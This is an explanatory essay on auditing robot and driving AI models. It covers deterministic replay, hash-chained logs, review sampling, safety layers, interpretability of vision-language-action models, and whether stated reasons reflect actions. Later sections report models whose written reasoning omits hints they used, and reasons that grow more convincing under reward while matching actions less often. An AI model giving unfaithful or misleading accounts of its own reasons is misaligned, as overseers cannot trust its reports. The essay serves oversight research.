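Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to add numbers in the same order for every batch size. This is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In the company's test, 1,000 requests took a server 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a lower average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the method mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

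Making one answer reproducible can slow the server for everyone who uses it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for a batch of 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 required a reproducible answer. They propose instead to generate the answer quickly, recalculate it in a fixed order and redo any part that differs. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

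*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fills each batch with dummy requests so that its size stays constant while the model generates an answer. One step took 19.4 milliseconds in normal operation, 88.4 with a fixed order of additions and 32.6 with *CoRun*. *Vosti* (2026) points out that a fixed order of additions doesn't help if the program that manages the requests gives the model a different input.

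These delays could be critical for a robot that runs its model five times a second, which leaves 200 milliseconds for each run. The fastest of the 18 robot models in the VLA-HWBench test took 77 milliseconds per run. If the slowdowns in the *CoRun* test carried over, doing additions in a fixed order would raise this to about 350 milliseconds, which is too slow, while the dummy requests would raise it to about 130 milliseconds.

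A robot with its own computer can avoid most of this overhead because its batch always contains one request. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model replayed exactly when it used a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. The overhead mainly affects fleets of robots that share a server, so requiring exact replay would favour putting the model inside the robot.

None of this guarantees the same result on different hardware. A manufacturer that wants to replay a 2028 accident exactly in 2031 should keep a working computer of the same type. Otherwise the auditor will have to accept an approximate match, such as a wheel speed within one millimetre a second of the recorded value. Ideally, the two sides should agree on the tolerance before an accident, when neither knows which answer would suit it. The manufacturer can also replay a random sample of decisions after every shift to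 find a missing seed or library before anyone needs the log.

### A hash chain with three entries

Exact replay can expose crude tampering, because an altered image may no longer lead to the recorded output. But a manufacturer that can run the model can also calculate a matching output for the altered image. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by linking its entries with hashes, which are short numbers calculated from data. Even a tiny change to the data almost always gives a different hash.

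In the log that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry contains a sequence number, the hash of the previous entry and its own hash. The program calculates the entry's own hash from its contents, its number and the previous hash. A toy version for a robot that slows down and stops multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the speed in centimetres a second, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

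| Entry | Speed | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 × 10 + 150 = 150 | 53 |
| 2 | 90 | 53 × 10 + 90 = 620 | 38 |
| 3 | 0 | 38 × 10 + 0 = 380 | 89 |

Suppose someone changes the speed in entry 2 from 90 to 40 to make it look as if the robot braked harder. The hash of entry 2 should now be 85, but the log still has 38. If the forger corrects that hash, the hash of entry 3 should be 74 instead of 89. If the forger corrects both hashes, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept a copy of the original hash, 89, can detect the change.

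The toy hash is easy to defeat. A speed of 187 in entry 2 also gives 38, because 187 is 97 more than 90. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so hashes for all 144,000 decisions take up less than 5 megabytes.

The copy of the latest hash has to be outside the manufacturer's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that people still have to trust the operator if the log is kept within the operator's systems. The robot could send its latest hash to an independent timestamping service every minute, or 480 hashes (about 15 kilobytes) a shift. A forger could then rewrite at most the last minute without leaving evidence. The service would learn nothing about the warehouse, because nobody can turn the hashes back into images.

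A hash chain can also allow private data to be deleted. The system in *aiAuthZ* can erase the encrypted contents of old entries and still verify the chain, because it keeps the hashes of those contents. A warehouse could delete images of its workers after a fixed period and still prove that nobody had altered the remaining entries.

However, the chain can't prove that the first entry was true. If a faulty sensor reports 150 centimetres a second when the robot is moving at 180, the log preserves the wrong number. The chain also can't prove that the log is complete, because a program can leave out an event before calculating the next hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for software agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

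*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log outside the software revealed all 28. The test used software agents, but the same reasoning applies to robots. A separate wheel-turn counter or a ceiling camera could reveal a false entry about the robot's speed.

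Running the model on a regular schedule also makes missing entries easier to detect. If it runs exactly five times a second and the log for an eight-hour shift contains 143,990 entries instead of 144,000, ten are missing. The count reveals deletions but not replacements, because a program could be written to fill the gap with invented entries. An authentic log can therefore show that a robot broke a rule, but not that it never did, even if the chain is unbroken.

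### How many decisions a reviewer has to check

If a reviewer spends one minute on each decision, reviewing a single shift takes 2,400 hours, or 300 eight-hour working days. That is impractical to do for every robot, so reviewers have to work with samples.

Suppose a fraction *p* of all decisions are faulty and a reviewer checks *n* decisions at random. The chance that any one of them is sound is 1 − *p*, so the chance of missing the fault completely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident of catching it at least once, the reviewer needs this chance to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

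*n* = ln 0.05 / ln (1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The sample size is therefore about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. By the same rule, if a reviewer checks 300 random decisions and finds no fault, the rate of faults is probably below 3/300, or 1%.

| Faulty decisions in the shift | Decisions to check | Time at one minute each |
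|---|---|---|
| 1,440 (1%) | 300 | 5 hours |
| 144 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 10 | 37,000 | 620 hours |
| 1 | 136,800 | 2,280 hours |

The last two rows account for the shift having only 144,000 decisions, because the rule of three would overestimate the sample size. To have a 95% chance of finding a single faulty decision, the reviewer has to check 95% of the decisions. Sampling therefore works well for common faults, but it is impractical for finding the one decision that injures someone.

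The required sample size depends on the fault rate, not the number of robots. If 100 robots run the same software in similar conditions, 3,000 random decisions from the whole fleet are enough to find a fault that affects one decision in 1,000. After an update, the reviewer should draw a new sample, because the earlier one is weak evidence about the new version.

The samples must be random and independent. A reviewer who watches one continuous minute of video sees 300 decisions, but they all come from the same situation, so the rule of three doesn't apply. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, they need to check twice as many decisions. They could easily miss that many with a learned model, because a strange movement may have a good reason and a normal-looking one may nearly cause an accident.

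Companies can reduce the work by having a program search the whole log for warning signs, such as a person within one metre of a moving robot, and pass those cases to a human reviewer. This finds the faults that someone thought to look for much more efficiently than random sampling does. But the program can't find a person whom the robot's sensors missed, so the reviewer still needs to check a random sample.

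### Checking every action before the robot moves

A manufacturer can also place a separate program between the model and the motors to allow or block each proposed action. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando, who works for Panasonic, argues that a VLA's output should count as a proposal, not a command. Ando suggests a standard form for such proposals that includes the intended task, limits on speed and force, an expiry time, what to do if the check fails, and an identifier that links the proposal to the log. An expiry time of 500 milliseconds, for instance, would stop the robot from carrying out a plan based on an old image.

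Suppose a site requires robots to stay at least one metre away from people, and the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared. A worker stands 1.2 metres ahead, which leaves 0.2 metres for braking. Ignoring reaction time, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 2 × 0.2), or about 0.9 metres per second. If the model proposes 1.5 metres per second, the safety layer blocks that speed and makes the robot slow down or stop.

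This verdict is far easier to audit than the model's output, because the auditor needs only the distance, the proposed speed and the written rule to repeat the calculation by hand. At 100 bytes each, the 144,000 verdicts from a whole shift take about 14 megabytes, and a program can recheck them all in moments. When the layer blocks an action, the log also accurately records why the robot slowed down, but for an allowed action it shows only that no rule was broken.

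The rules also cover only the dangers that people anticipated when writing them. A robot that carries a leaking drum of cleaning fluid slowly and at a safe distance from everyone breaks no rule about speed or distance. Ando's design also checks whether the intended outcome is dangerous, but software would have to understand the situation to make that judgement. If another learned model makes it, the judgement is as hard to explain as the original proposal.

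Repeating the calculation won't reveal a blind spot that the layer shares with the model. If a pallet hides a worker from the one camera they both use and the nearest visible person is 3 metres away, the layer calculates a limit of 2.8 metres a second and allows the proposed 1.5, even if the worker is about to step out.

Shared blind spots greatly reduce the benefit of a second check. Suppose the model and the layer each miss one person in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If half of the model's misses come from blocked views that also make the layer miss the person, both miss the same person at least once in 2,000 cases, or 500 times as often. Stanford Law School recommends additional sensors, more cautious behaviour when something blocks the view, and physical restrictions on the workspace. Additional sensors would also help the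 auditor, who could compare the layer's verdicts with footage from a ceiling camera.

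## Reading the internals of robot models

An exact replay reproduces every number that a robot's neural network computed before an accident, but the numbers have no labels, so an investigator still can't tell why the robot moved as it did. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers represent, and since 2025 they have applied their methods to vision-language-action models (VLAs) and end-to-end driving models.

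### Why a complete log is not an explanation

Each of these numbers, or activations, belongs to one unit of the network. Networks usually represent many more concepts than they have units, so the concepts share units. Researchers call this superposition. Because of it, there may be no single unit whose activation is high whenever a person stands in the robot's path.

A toy network with two units and three concepts shows the difficulty. Each concept, when present, adds these amounts to the units:

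| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person ahead | 2 | 0 |
| Pallet ahead | −1 | 1 |
| Gripper about to close | −1 | −1 |

All three concepts change unit 1, and the pallet and the closing gripper also change unit 2. If the log shows (1, 1), a person and a pallet could have produced it, because (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1). A person and a pallet, both at double strength, plus a closing gripper could also have produced it, because (4, 0) + (−2, 2) + (−1, −1) = (1, 1). The log is complete and accurate, but an analyst can't tell from it whether the gripper was about to close. To choose between the two readings, the analyst must also assume something, usually that only a few concepts are present at a time.

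The analyst also has no specification to compare the numbers with, whereas investigators of the 737 MAX crashes had one for MCAS. Even if the analyst finds the pattern for "person ahead" in a robot's network, no document states how strong it should be when the person is three metres away. The analyst can compare it with the same pattern in successful runs, but an unusual value isn't necessarily wrong.

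### Heat maps of influential pixels

Heat maps, also called saliency maps, are the oldest of the common methods. EASA gives them as an example of an explanation. Many versions colour each pixel by how much the model's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. After an accident, the map might show a bright patch over a worker's vest.

Early tests were discouraging. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some methods produced maps that were insensitive to the network's weights or to the labels it had learned from. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that the maps marked as important and retrained the networks. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that several methods picked pixels about as well as a random ranking.

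Later results are mixed. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), heat maps for a network that recognises hand signs lost all resemblance to the hand once the researchers randomised the network's final layers, as they should. But the tests also have flaws. Most of them hide pixels and measure the effect, and an image with holes in it may disrupt a network's output simply because the training data contained no such images. Different tests also rank the same methods differently, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out the underlying problem, which is that people can mark where an object is in an image, but nobody has a record of the evidence the network relied on.

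Even an accurate map shows only where the influential pixels are. A bright patch over the worker wouldn't show whether the network represented her as a person or as an orange object. *Driving the Wrong Way* adds that maps highlight the most prominent factor, although several may affect a driving decision.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one chosen fact from a model's activations. To build one, an analyst records activations from many camera frames, labels each frame "person ahead" or "nobody ahead", and fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new frames, the activations contain that information.

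However, the model may not use the information that a probe finds. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained probes on the part of the VLA π₀.₅ that processes images and text. The probes scored 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On an untrained copy of the model, they still scored 0.87, because the image and the joint readings pass through an untrained network too. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that probes could identify the type of instruction in five VLAs with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π₀.₅ not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

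Probes also find only what the analyst thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of "features", nearly all of which are zero at any moment. It then rebuilds the original activations *x* from that list by adding up a fixed direction *uᵢ* for each feature, multiplied by the feature's strength *αᵢ*. Training minimises

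‖*x* − Σ *αᵢuᵢ*‖² + λ Σ *αᵢ*

This formula leaves out a constant offset. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. In the toy network, the second term favours the reading with only the person and the pallet over the one that also includes the gripper.

Ahmed and colleagues used this method on OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion weights. They turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, about 50 of which were active at once. They named the features using a fixed rule, rather than by looking at the frames in which each one was strongest, as researchers often do. A feature could be named "gripper closing next" only if the gripper was about to close at least 90% of the times the feature was active, including in new episodes.

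### Why only interventions test cause

Suppose one feature represents a person ahead and leads the robot to brake, while another only registers that the robot is slowing down. If both are active in the same frames, a log can't show which one causes the braking. An analyst can find out by switching off each feature in turn and rerunning the model on the same input. If the brake command disappears only when the "person" feature is off, that feature is part of the cause.

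An analyst can also hold a feature at a high value, or replace activations with those from another run (activation patching). A proper test includes a control, such as a change of the same size in a random direction, because a large enough change can disrupt any network.

Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tested, probably because the models represent the same concept in several features. A model may therefore use a feature even if switching it off has no effect.

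The opposite problem appears in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which ranked features of π₀.₅'s action expert, the part that produces its movements, in three ways. With any of the rankings, switching off a single top feature cut the success rate from 96% to between 0 and 15%. Such features seem necessary for almost any movement, so they don't explain why the robot made a particular one.

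### Experiments on robots and driving models

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) was the first work to steer VLAs through their internal features. The researchers used single units instead of an autoencoder. Each unit adds a fixed vector to the network's running result, and the researchers identified the words each vector makes more likely. They then held groups of units associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" at a high value. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, OpenVLA's gripper moved about 28% farther with the "fast" units held high than with the "slow" ones.

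On a real UR5 robot arm running a related model, π₀-FAST, the "low" units produced the lowest paths and the "slow" units the slowest movements, but "high" and "fast" made little difference. In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unmodified command, so the effects on speed were only predicted. Häon and colleagues warn that a vector that means "up" in one setting may behave differently in another. An investigator therefore couldn't safely reuse a list of meanings from an earlier model.

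Autoencoder features allowed more specific changes to a robot's behavior. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature in π₀.₅ that became active when the gripper was lined up above an object. Strengthening this feature in simulation made the arm hover over the object without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

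Ahmed and colleagues measured such effects more systematically. In OpenVLA, they tested 14 combinations of movement and task set, holding one feature at a high value each time. In 12 of them, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while the controls barely changed it. In π₀.₅, the same procedure on a feature whose name correctly predicted movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, so an analyst who trusted the name without testing it would have been wrong about the direction of the feature's effect.

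Grant and colleagues recorded whole sets of activations from π₀.₅ during one task and used them to replace those in the last two layers of the action expert during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. The figures were 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a real UR10e arm running π₀.₅, the arm followed the recorded task in 44 of 52 trials, compared with 1 of 48 when the researchers made random changes of the same size. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials.

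They conclude that the models store movements as fixed positions in the workspace, which would explain why VLAs often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the last layers are so close to the output that overwriting them almost amounts to replaying the recorded movement. Without the copied activations, the arm reached for the object in its new place.

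*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a small driving model with one front camera, using Waymo's public driving data. Groups of autoencoder features distinguished left turns, right turns and straight driving with 98.3% accuracy, but the model receives the intended route as an input, which makes this result less impressive. The researchers also edited the camera images. In one case, turning a green traffic light red changed the planned path from driving on to stopping.

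They then checked whether the features that responded to such edits also affected braking. They strengthened each feature directly and compared the effect on braking with the feature's response to the edit. The two matched in direction in 61% of cases, against about 50% by chance, and the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.172). A feature that responds to a red light may therefore have little effect on whether the model brakes for it. The tests were also "open-loop", meaning the model planned paths for recorded images but no car drove them.

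### After one collision

Consider a warehouse robot with a VLA that has hit a worker standing in plain view of its camera. The analyst has an exact replay, the model's weights and an autoencoder trained on earlier shifts. A reasonable investigation would have three steps:

1. **Look for the worker in the activations.** The analyst uses a probe or a "person ahead" feature. If neither finds her, the model may have failed to detect her.
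2. **Strengthen the feature and run the decision again.** If the model now brakes, and random changes of the same size have no effect, a stronger response to the worker would have been enough to produce a brake command.
3. **Copy in activations from a similar run in which the robot stopped.** The analyst does this for one small group at a time. The groups that bring back the brake command contain the difference that mattered.

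Testing every feature this way would take too long. *Driving the Wrong Way* describes a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the influence of all features at once, then runs the exact test only on the most promising ones.

The analyst could then report, for example, that the activations contained information about the worker but that this information had too little effect on the command. This would reveal more than a log of inputs and outputs. But the replay covers only one decision at a time. If the robot had braked, its next camera images would have been different, and the log doesn't contain those images. To find out whether braking would have saved the worker, the analyst needs a simulator, like the one Volvo used after the Tempe crash.

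Ahmed and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how often such a diagnosis is right. Their system monitors named features while the robot works and raises an alarm when they depart from the pattern of successful attempts. A language model then turns the record of active features into a short diagnosis. If a gripper closes too early, for instance, the record may show that "gripper closing next" was active while "gripper near bowl" was not. A person watching the robot couldn't tell this from a misjudged position. The researchers compared the type of failure in each diagnosis with what had physically happened:

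| Model and tasks | Failures scored | Correct type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated, "Spatial" tasks | 19 | 2 |
| OpenVLA, simulated, "Object" tasks | 14 | 9 |
| OpenVLA, simulated, "Goal" tasks | 15 | 4 |
| π₀.₅, real arm, pot and lid on a stove | 8 | 3 |
| π₀.₅, real arm, stacking cups | 10 | 4 |

Overall, the diagnosis was right in 15 of 48 simulated OpenVLA failures (31%) and 33% of simulated π₀.₅ failures. A simple rule applied to the same records did about as well, so a better language model probably wouldn't help much. The system also reported faults where there were none. In the cup task, it described only one or two of the eight successful attempts as normal.

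These figures concern the type of failure, such as whether the robot never grasped a lid or grasped it but didn't put it in place, which a camera could often show. The researchers couldn't score the internal causes in the same way because they had no independent record of them, so the error rate for the fourth audit question, why the machine produced its output, is unknown. A method that gets the type of failure wrong about two times in three is unlikely to be reliable about the cause.

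### The case for optimism and the case for doubt

Optimists can point out that a robot's model is easier to examine than a human witness, who may forget what happened or refuse an interview. After the Tempe crash, investigators couldn't put the operator back in the car and repeat the last six seconds without her phone. With a robot's model, they can repeat a decision thousands of times, change one thing each time and inspect every number the model computes.

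Internal features are also already useful for detecting failures. In simulation, the alarm that Ahmed and colleagues built for π₀.₅ caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) read and adjusted the internal signals of π₀.₅ during operation, which added about 1% to computing time. A robot could therefore store a few such readings with its ordinary log.

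Sceptics reply that a list of features is incomplete and may omit the cause of an accident. The autoencoder that Ahmed and colleagues trained for OpenVLA's Spatial tasks failed to account for 22.3% of the variation in activations when objects started in new positions. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in a middle layer of OpenVLA with a rebuilt version, the success rate fell from 68% to zero, even though the rebuilt version preserved 99.9% of the variation. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so small errors can change the choice and then accumulate. π₀.₅, which outputs continuous values, still succeeded at least 95% of the time in the same test. An investigator should therefore check that the robot still works with the rebuilt activations before relying on the features.

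The findings can also depend on the method. Swann and colleagues judged 79% of a sample of features interpretable, but classed between 89% and 99.6% of all features as memorised, meaning they responded to particular training episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result came from averaging the activations for a whole image before training the autoencoder, and from naming features by eye. When they skipped the averaging and named features by a fixed rule, they found features that kept their meaning in new situations. But they counted at most 59 features, out of 16,384 in an OpenVLA autoencoder, that kept a name for a movement or a state of the task. The others may represent concepts that weren't on the researchers' list, or they may be memorised. Two experts in a court case could therefore examine the same robot and disagree about whether it had repeated a memorised movement.

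A second analyst can check the first one's answer by training another autoencoder without seeing the first one's results. When Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders for OpenVLA from different random starts, the two shared 81% to 83% of their named features. That is encouraging, but both were trained with the same method and could share its mistakes. A more convincing test would be for the analyst to write down a prediction, such as "with this feature at double strength, the robot will brake for people in grey", and for someone else to test it in new scenes. Most of these tests would have to be done in simulation. Jin and colleagues limited the changes they made on a real robot because a badly chosen one could cause large movements and endanger people nearby.

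Neither check would measure how often analysts are wrong about causes. Researchers could measure this by planting the cause themselves, much as the RoboTIPS team staged accidents to test its recorder. They could train a robot model to ignore people in grey clothing, let it cause collisions in a simulator, and give the logs and weights to analysts who don't know about the defect. The success rate would be the share of analysts who found it, though defects that arise by accident in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

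## Driving and robot models that state their reasons

Investigators need experts, an exact replay and many experiments to find a cause in a network's activations. Some models output a reason in words along with each action. NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, for example, write sentences such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". If these sentences were reliable, anyone who could read the log could find out why the machine produced its output, which is the fourth audit question.

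### When the system produces the reason

Some systems state their reasons after they act. Davies (2023), in *UK AI company launches self-drive tech that explains actions*, described Lingo-1, a model from the British company Wayve that answers questions about why it took an action. When someone asked about hazards on a street in north London, it mentioned a row of parked cars. An answer written afterwards may be correct, but it can't have influenced the movement, so this design doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is what caused the action.

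From the camera images and the car's recent motion (*o*), Alpamayo first generates text giving a reason (*z*) with probability p(*z* | *o*), and then a path (*a*) with probability p(*a* | *z*, *o*). Because the second step also includes *o*, the path can depend on the images and motion directly. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Alpamayo that computes the path has access to the language model's stored values for the images and motion history as well as for the text. The text is therefore available when the path is computed, but the design doesn't guarantee that it influences the path.

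Other systems compute the action *a* from the values *c* of readable concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The last step is p(*a* | *c*), so the images can affect the action only through *c*, and a log of *c* contains everything that step used. However, the value labelled "close to cyclist" may also rise for motorcycles, or fail to rise for some cyclists.

### How Alpamayo learned to write reasons

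NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the company made 700,000 video segments with written reasons. Each centres on a moment when a human driver was about to act, typically half a second before the car began to slow down or steer. Labellers watched the two seconds before that moment and noted what might matter, such as a red light or a pedestrian. They then watched the next six seconds, chose what the driver did from a fixed list of seven speed decisions and eight steering decisions, and wrote a sentence linking the decision to things they had noted. People produced about a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 produced the rest.

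Splitting the video keeps labellers from citing an event that the driver could not have seen yet. But the labellers inferred the reasons from video and vehicle data, already knowing what the driver had done. Alpamayo therefore learned to write the reasons an outsider would give for a human driver's actions, rather than to report its own computation.

After the model had learned to imitate these sentences and the drivers' paths, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward. For the first, another large model graded the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labeller's sentence. For the second, a program converted the path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate", and gave one point if they matched the behaviour described in the text, or zero if they didn't. The third reward was for safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's. NVIDIA tested combinations of these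 rewards on a small version of the model:

| Training | Path error | Grade for the text | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reward for the text | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for text and match | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With all three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the text, the stated reasons became more convincing and matched the car's path less often. The reward for matching fixed this, but it checks only what the car does. If the text cites a pedestrian and the car actually slows for a red light, the two still match.

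*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves the model's actions and "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose them. Alpamayo's reasoning seems to be functional. On difficult scenes, training with reasons cut the path error by 12% compared with training on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases instead of 17%. These gains don't show that the reasoning is faithful, because learning to write reasons could improve a model's grasp of traffic even if the finished model ignores the text when it computes a path.

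### What happens when researchers edit the reason

Research on language models gave grounds to doubt the reasons that models state. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. The same year, Arcuschin and colleagues found that some models would answer yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and give a plausible argument each time.

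A driving model outputs a path instead of a yes or no, so researchers can measure how far the path moves. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text that four models had written and had each model compute a new path from the same images. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, because any change of wording can shift the path slightly. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. These are the average shifts in metres for three of the models on the same set of scenes:

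| Change | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Negate the decision | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Rewrite it as a different decision | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 |

AutoVLA's path moved most when the text was removed, so it seems to depend on the presence of text but little on its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, does respond to the meaning, but the largest shift from changing its text was less than a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras.

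Whether 0.64 metres is too little depends on the edit. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the path by only a metre or two. But a car travelling at 10 metres a second stops after 20 metres if it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and covers 60 metres in six seconds if it keeps going, so changing "stop" to "keep going" should move the end of the path by about 40 metres. On average, the edits moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres. This average mixes edits to speed and steering, so it can't show how often a stated decision to stop controls the brakes.

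*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme result. Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change at all when it was given several contradictory reasons, but this was tested on only one scene. The paper also reports that, across 13 models, answering questions about causes correctly had almost no correlation with predicting accurate paths (*r* = −0.1). That is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a model could follow its own reasons closely and still drive badly.

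### How often the reason and the path disagree

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with the paths that accompanied them. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes (46%). For Alpamayo-R1, it did so in 59 of 121 (49%). These results are no better than a coin toss, but the test may understate how often the paths match the reasons. Alpamayo's list of decisions includes brief nudges around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its original position, so the end of the path may not show which way the car swerved.

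AutoVLA's paths ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in another. But the editing experiment showed that its path hardly depends on the text's content. The text and path probably agree because the model derives both from the same images and driving instruction. An auditor who checked only whether the reasons matched the actions would miss this and give AutoVLA a good mark. Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally, treating consistency with the action as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

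Their own tests measured disagreement more broadly. They trained several versions of a driving model and used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each path carried out the decision in the text. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the path matched the decision 60% of the time after imitation alone, 74% after reinforcement learning on path accuracy, and 83% when the training also rewarded consistency. The last figure may be somewhat too high, because Gemini had also labelled the data for the model that gave this reward.

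Rare dangers are harder for these models. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text was appropriate to the danger in 17% of them and its path in 15%, but both were appropriate in only 5%, or about three scenes. In one scene where they didn't match, the model wrote that the car would yield to a cyclist but planned a path that steered without slowing down. The version trained for consistency got both right in about five scenes, which is too small a difference to show much. The models weren't trained on generated images, so they might do better with real hazards.

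The text seems to depend on what is in the images. Manalu and colleagues erased the object a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text didn't mention the object in any of the scenes they evaluated, although the new path didn't always follow the new text.

### Robots that follow the text more closely

Stated reasons can have a much stronger effect on a robot's actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested the model DeepThinkVLA on simulated tabletop tasks. The researchers swapped one object for another in the instruction, which made the robot fail more often. They then replaced the model's written reasoning with the text it had produced for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, even though the instruction was still wrong.

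Errors in the text were most harmful in tasks where only language determined the goal, such as when a robot has to be told which object on a table to pick up. That may help explain why the driving models respond so weakly to such errors, since a picture of a road usually shows most of what a driver needs to know.

*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports that the success rate of a robot model trained only to imitate written reasons fell by 32.0 percentage points when conditions changed, almost the same as the 31.6-point drop for a model without reasons. The paper concludes that the model must also be trained with rewards for completing the task before its reasoning becomes useful.

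A robot can follow its written plan and still fail to carry out the action. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a gap between this plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions. If the plan is to pick up a cup and the gripper closes a centimetre too early, the plan may well have guided the movement. To check, an investigator has to change the plan and see whether the arm moves differently.

### Motional and MIT's readable concepts

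The robotaxi company Motional and researchers at MIT built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a system that computes a self-driving car's path from concepts. It appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers inserted CW-Net into the middle of an existing learned planner. It turns the planner's internal values into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and the last part of the planner has to use these to choose a path. A display shows the same concepts to the person in the car while it drives. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer who helped lead the research, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that its driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

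In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", so the planner was responding to a vehicle that didn't exist. A camera log would have supported the driver's mistaken explanation.

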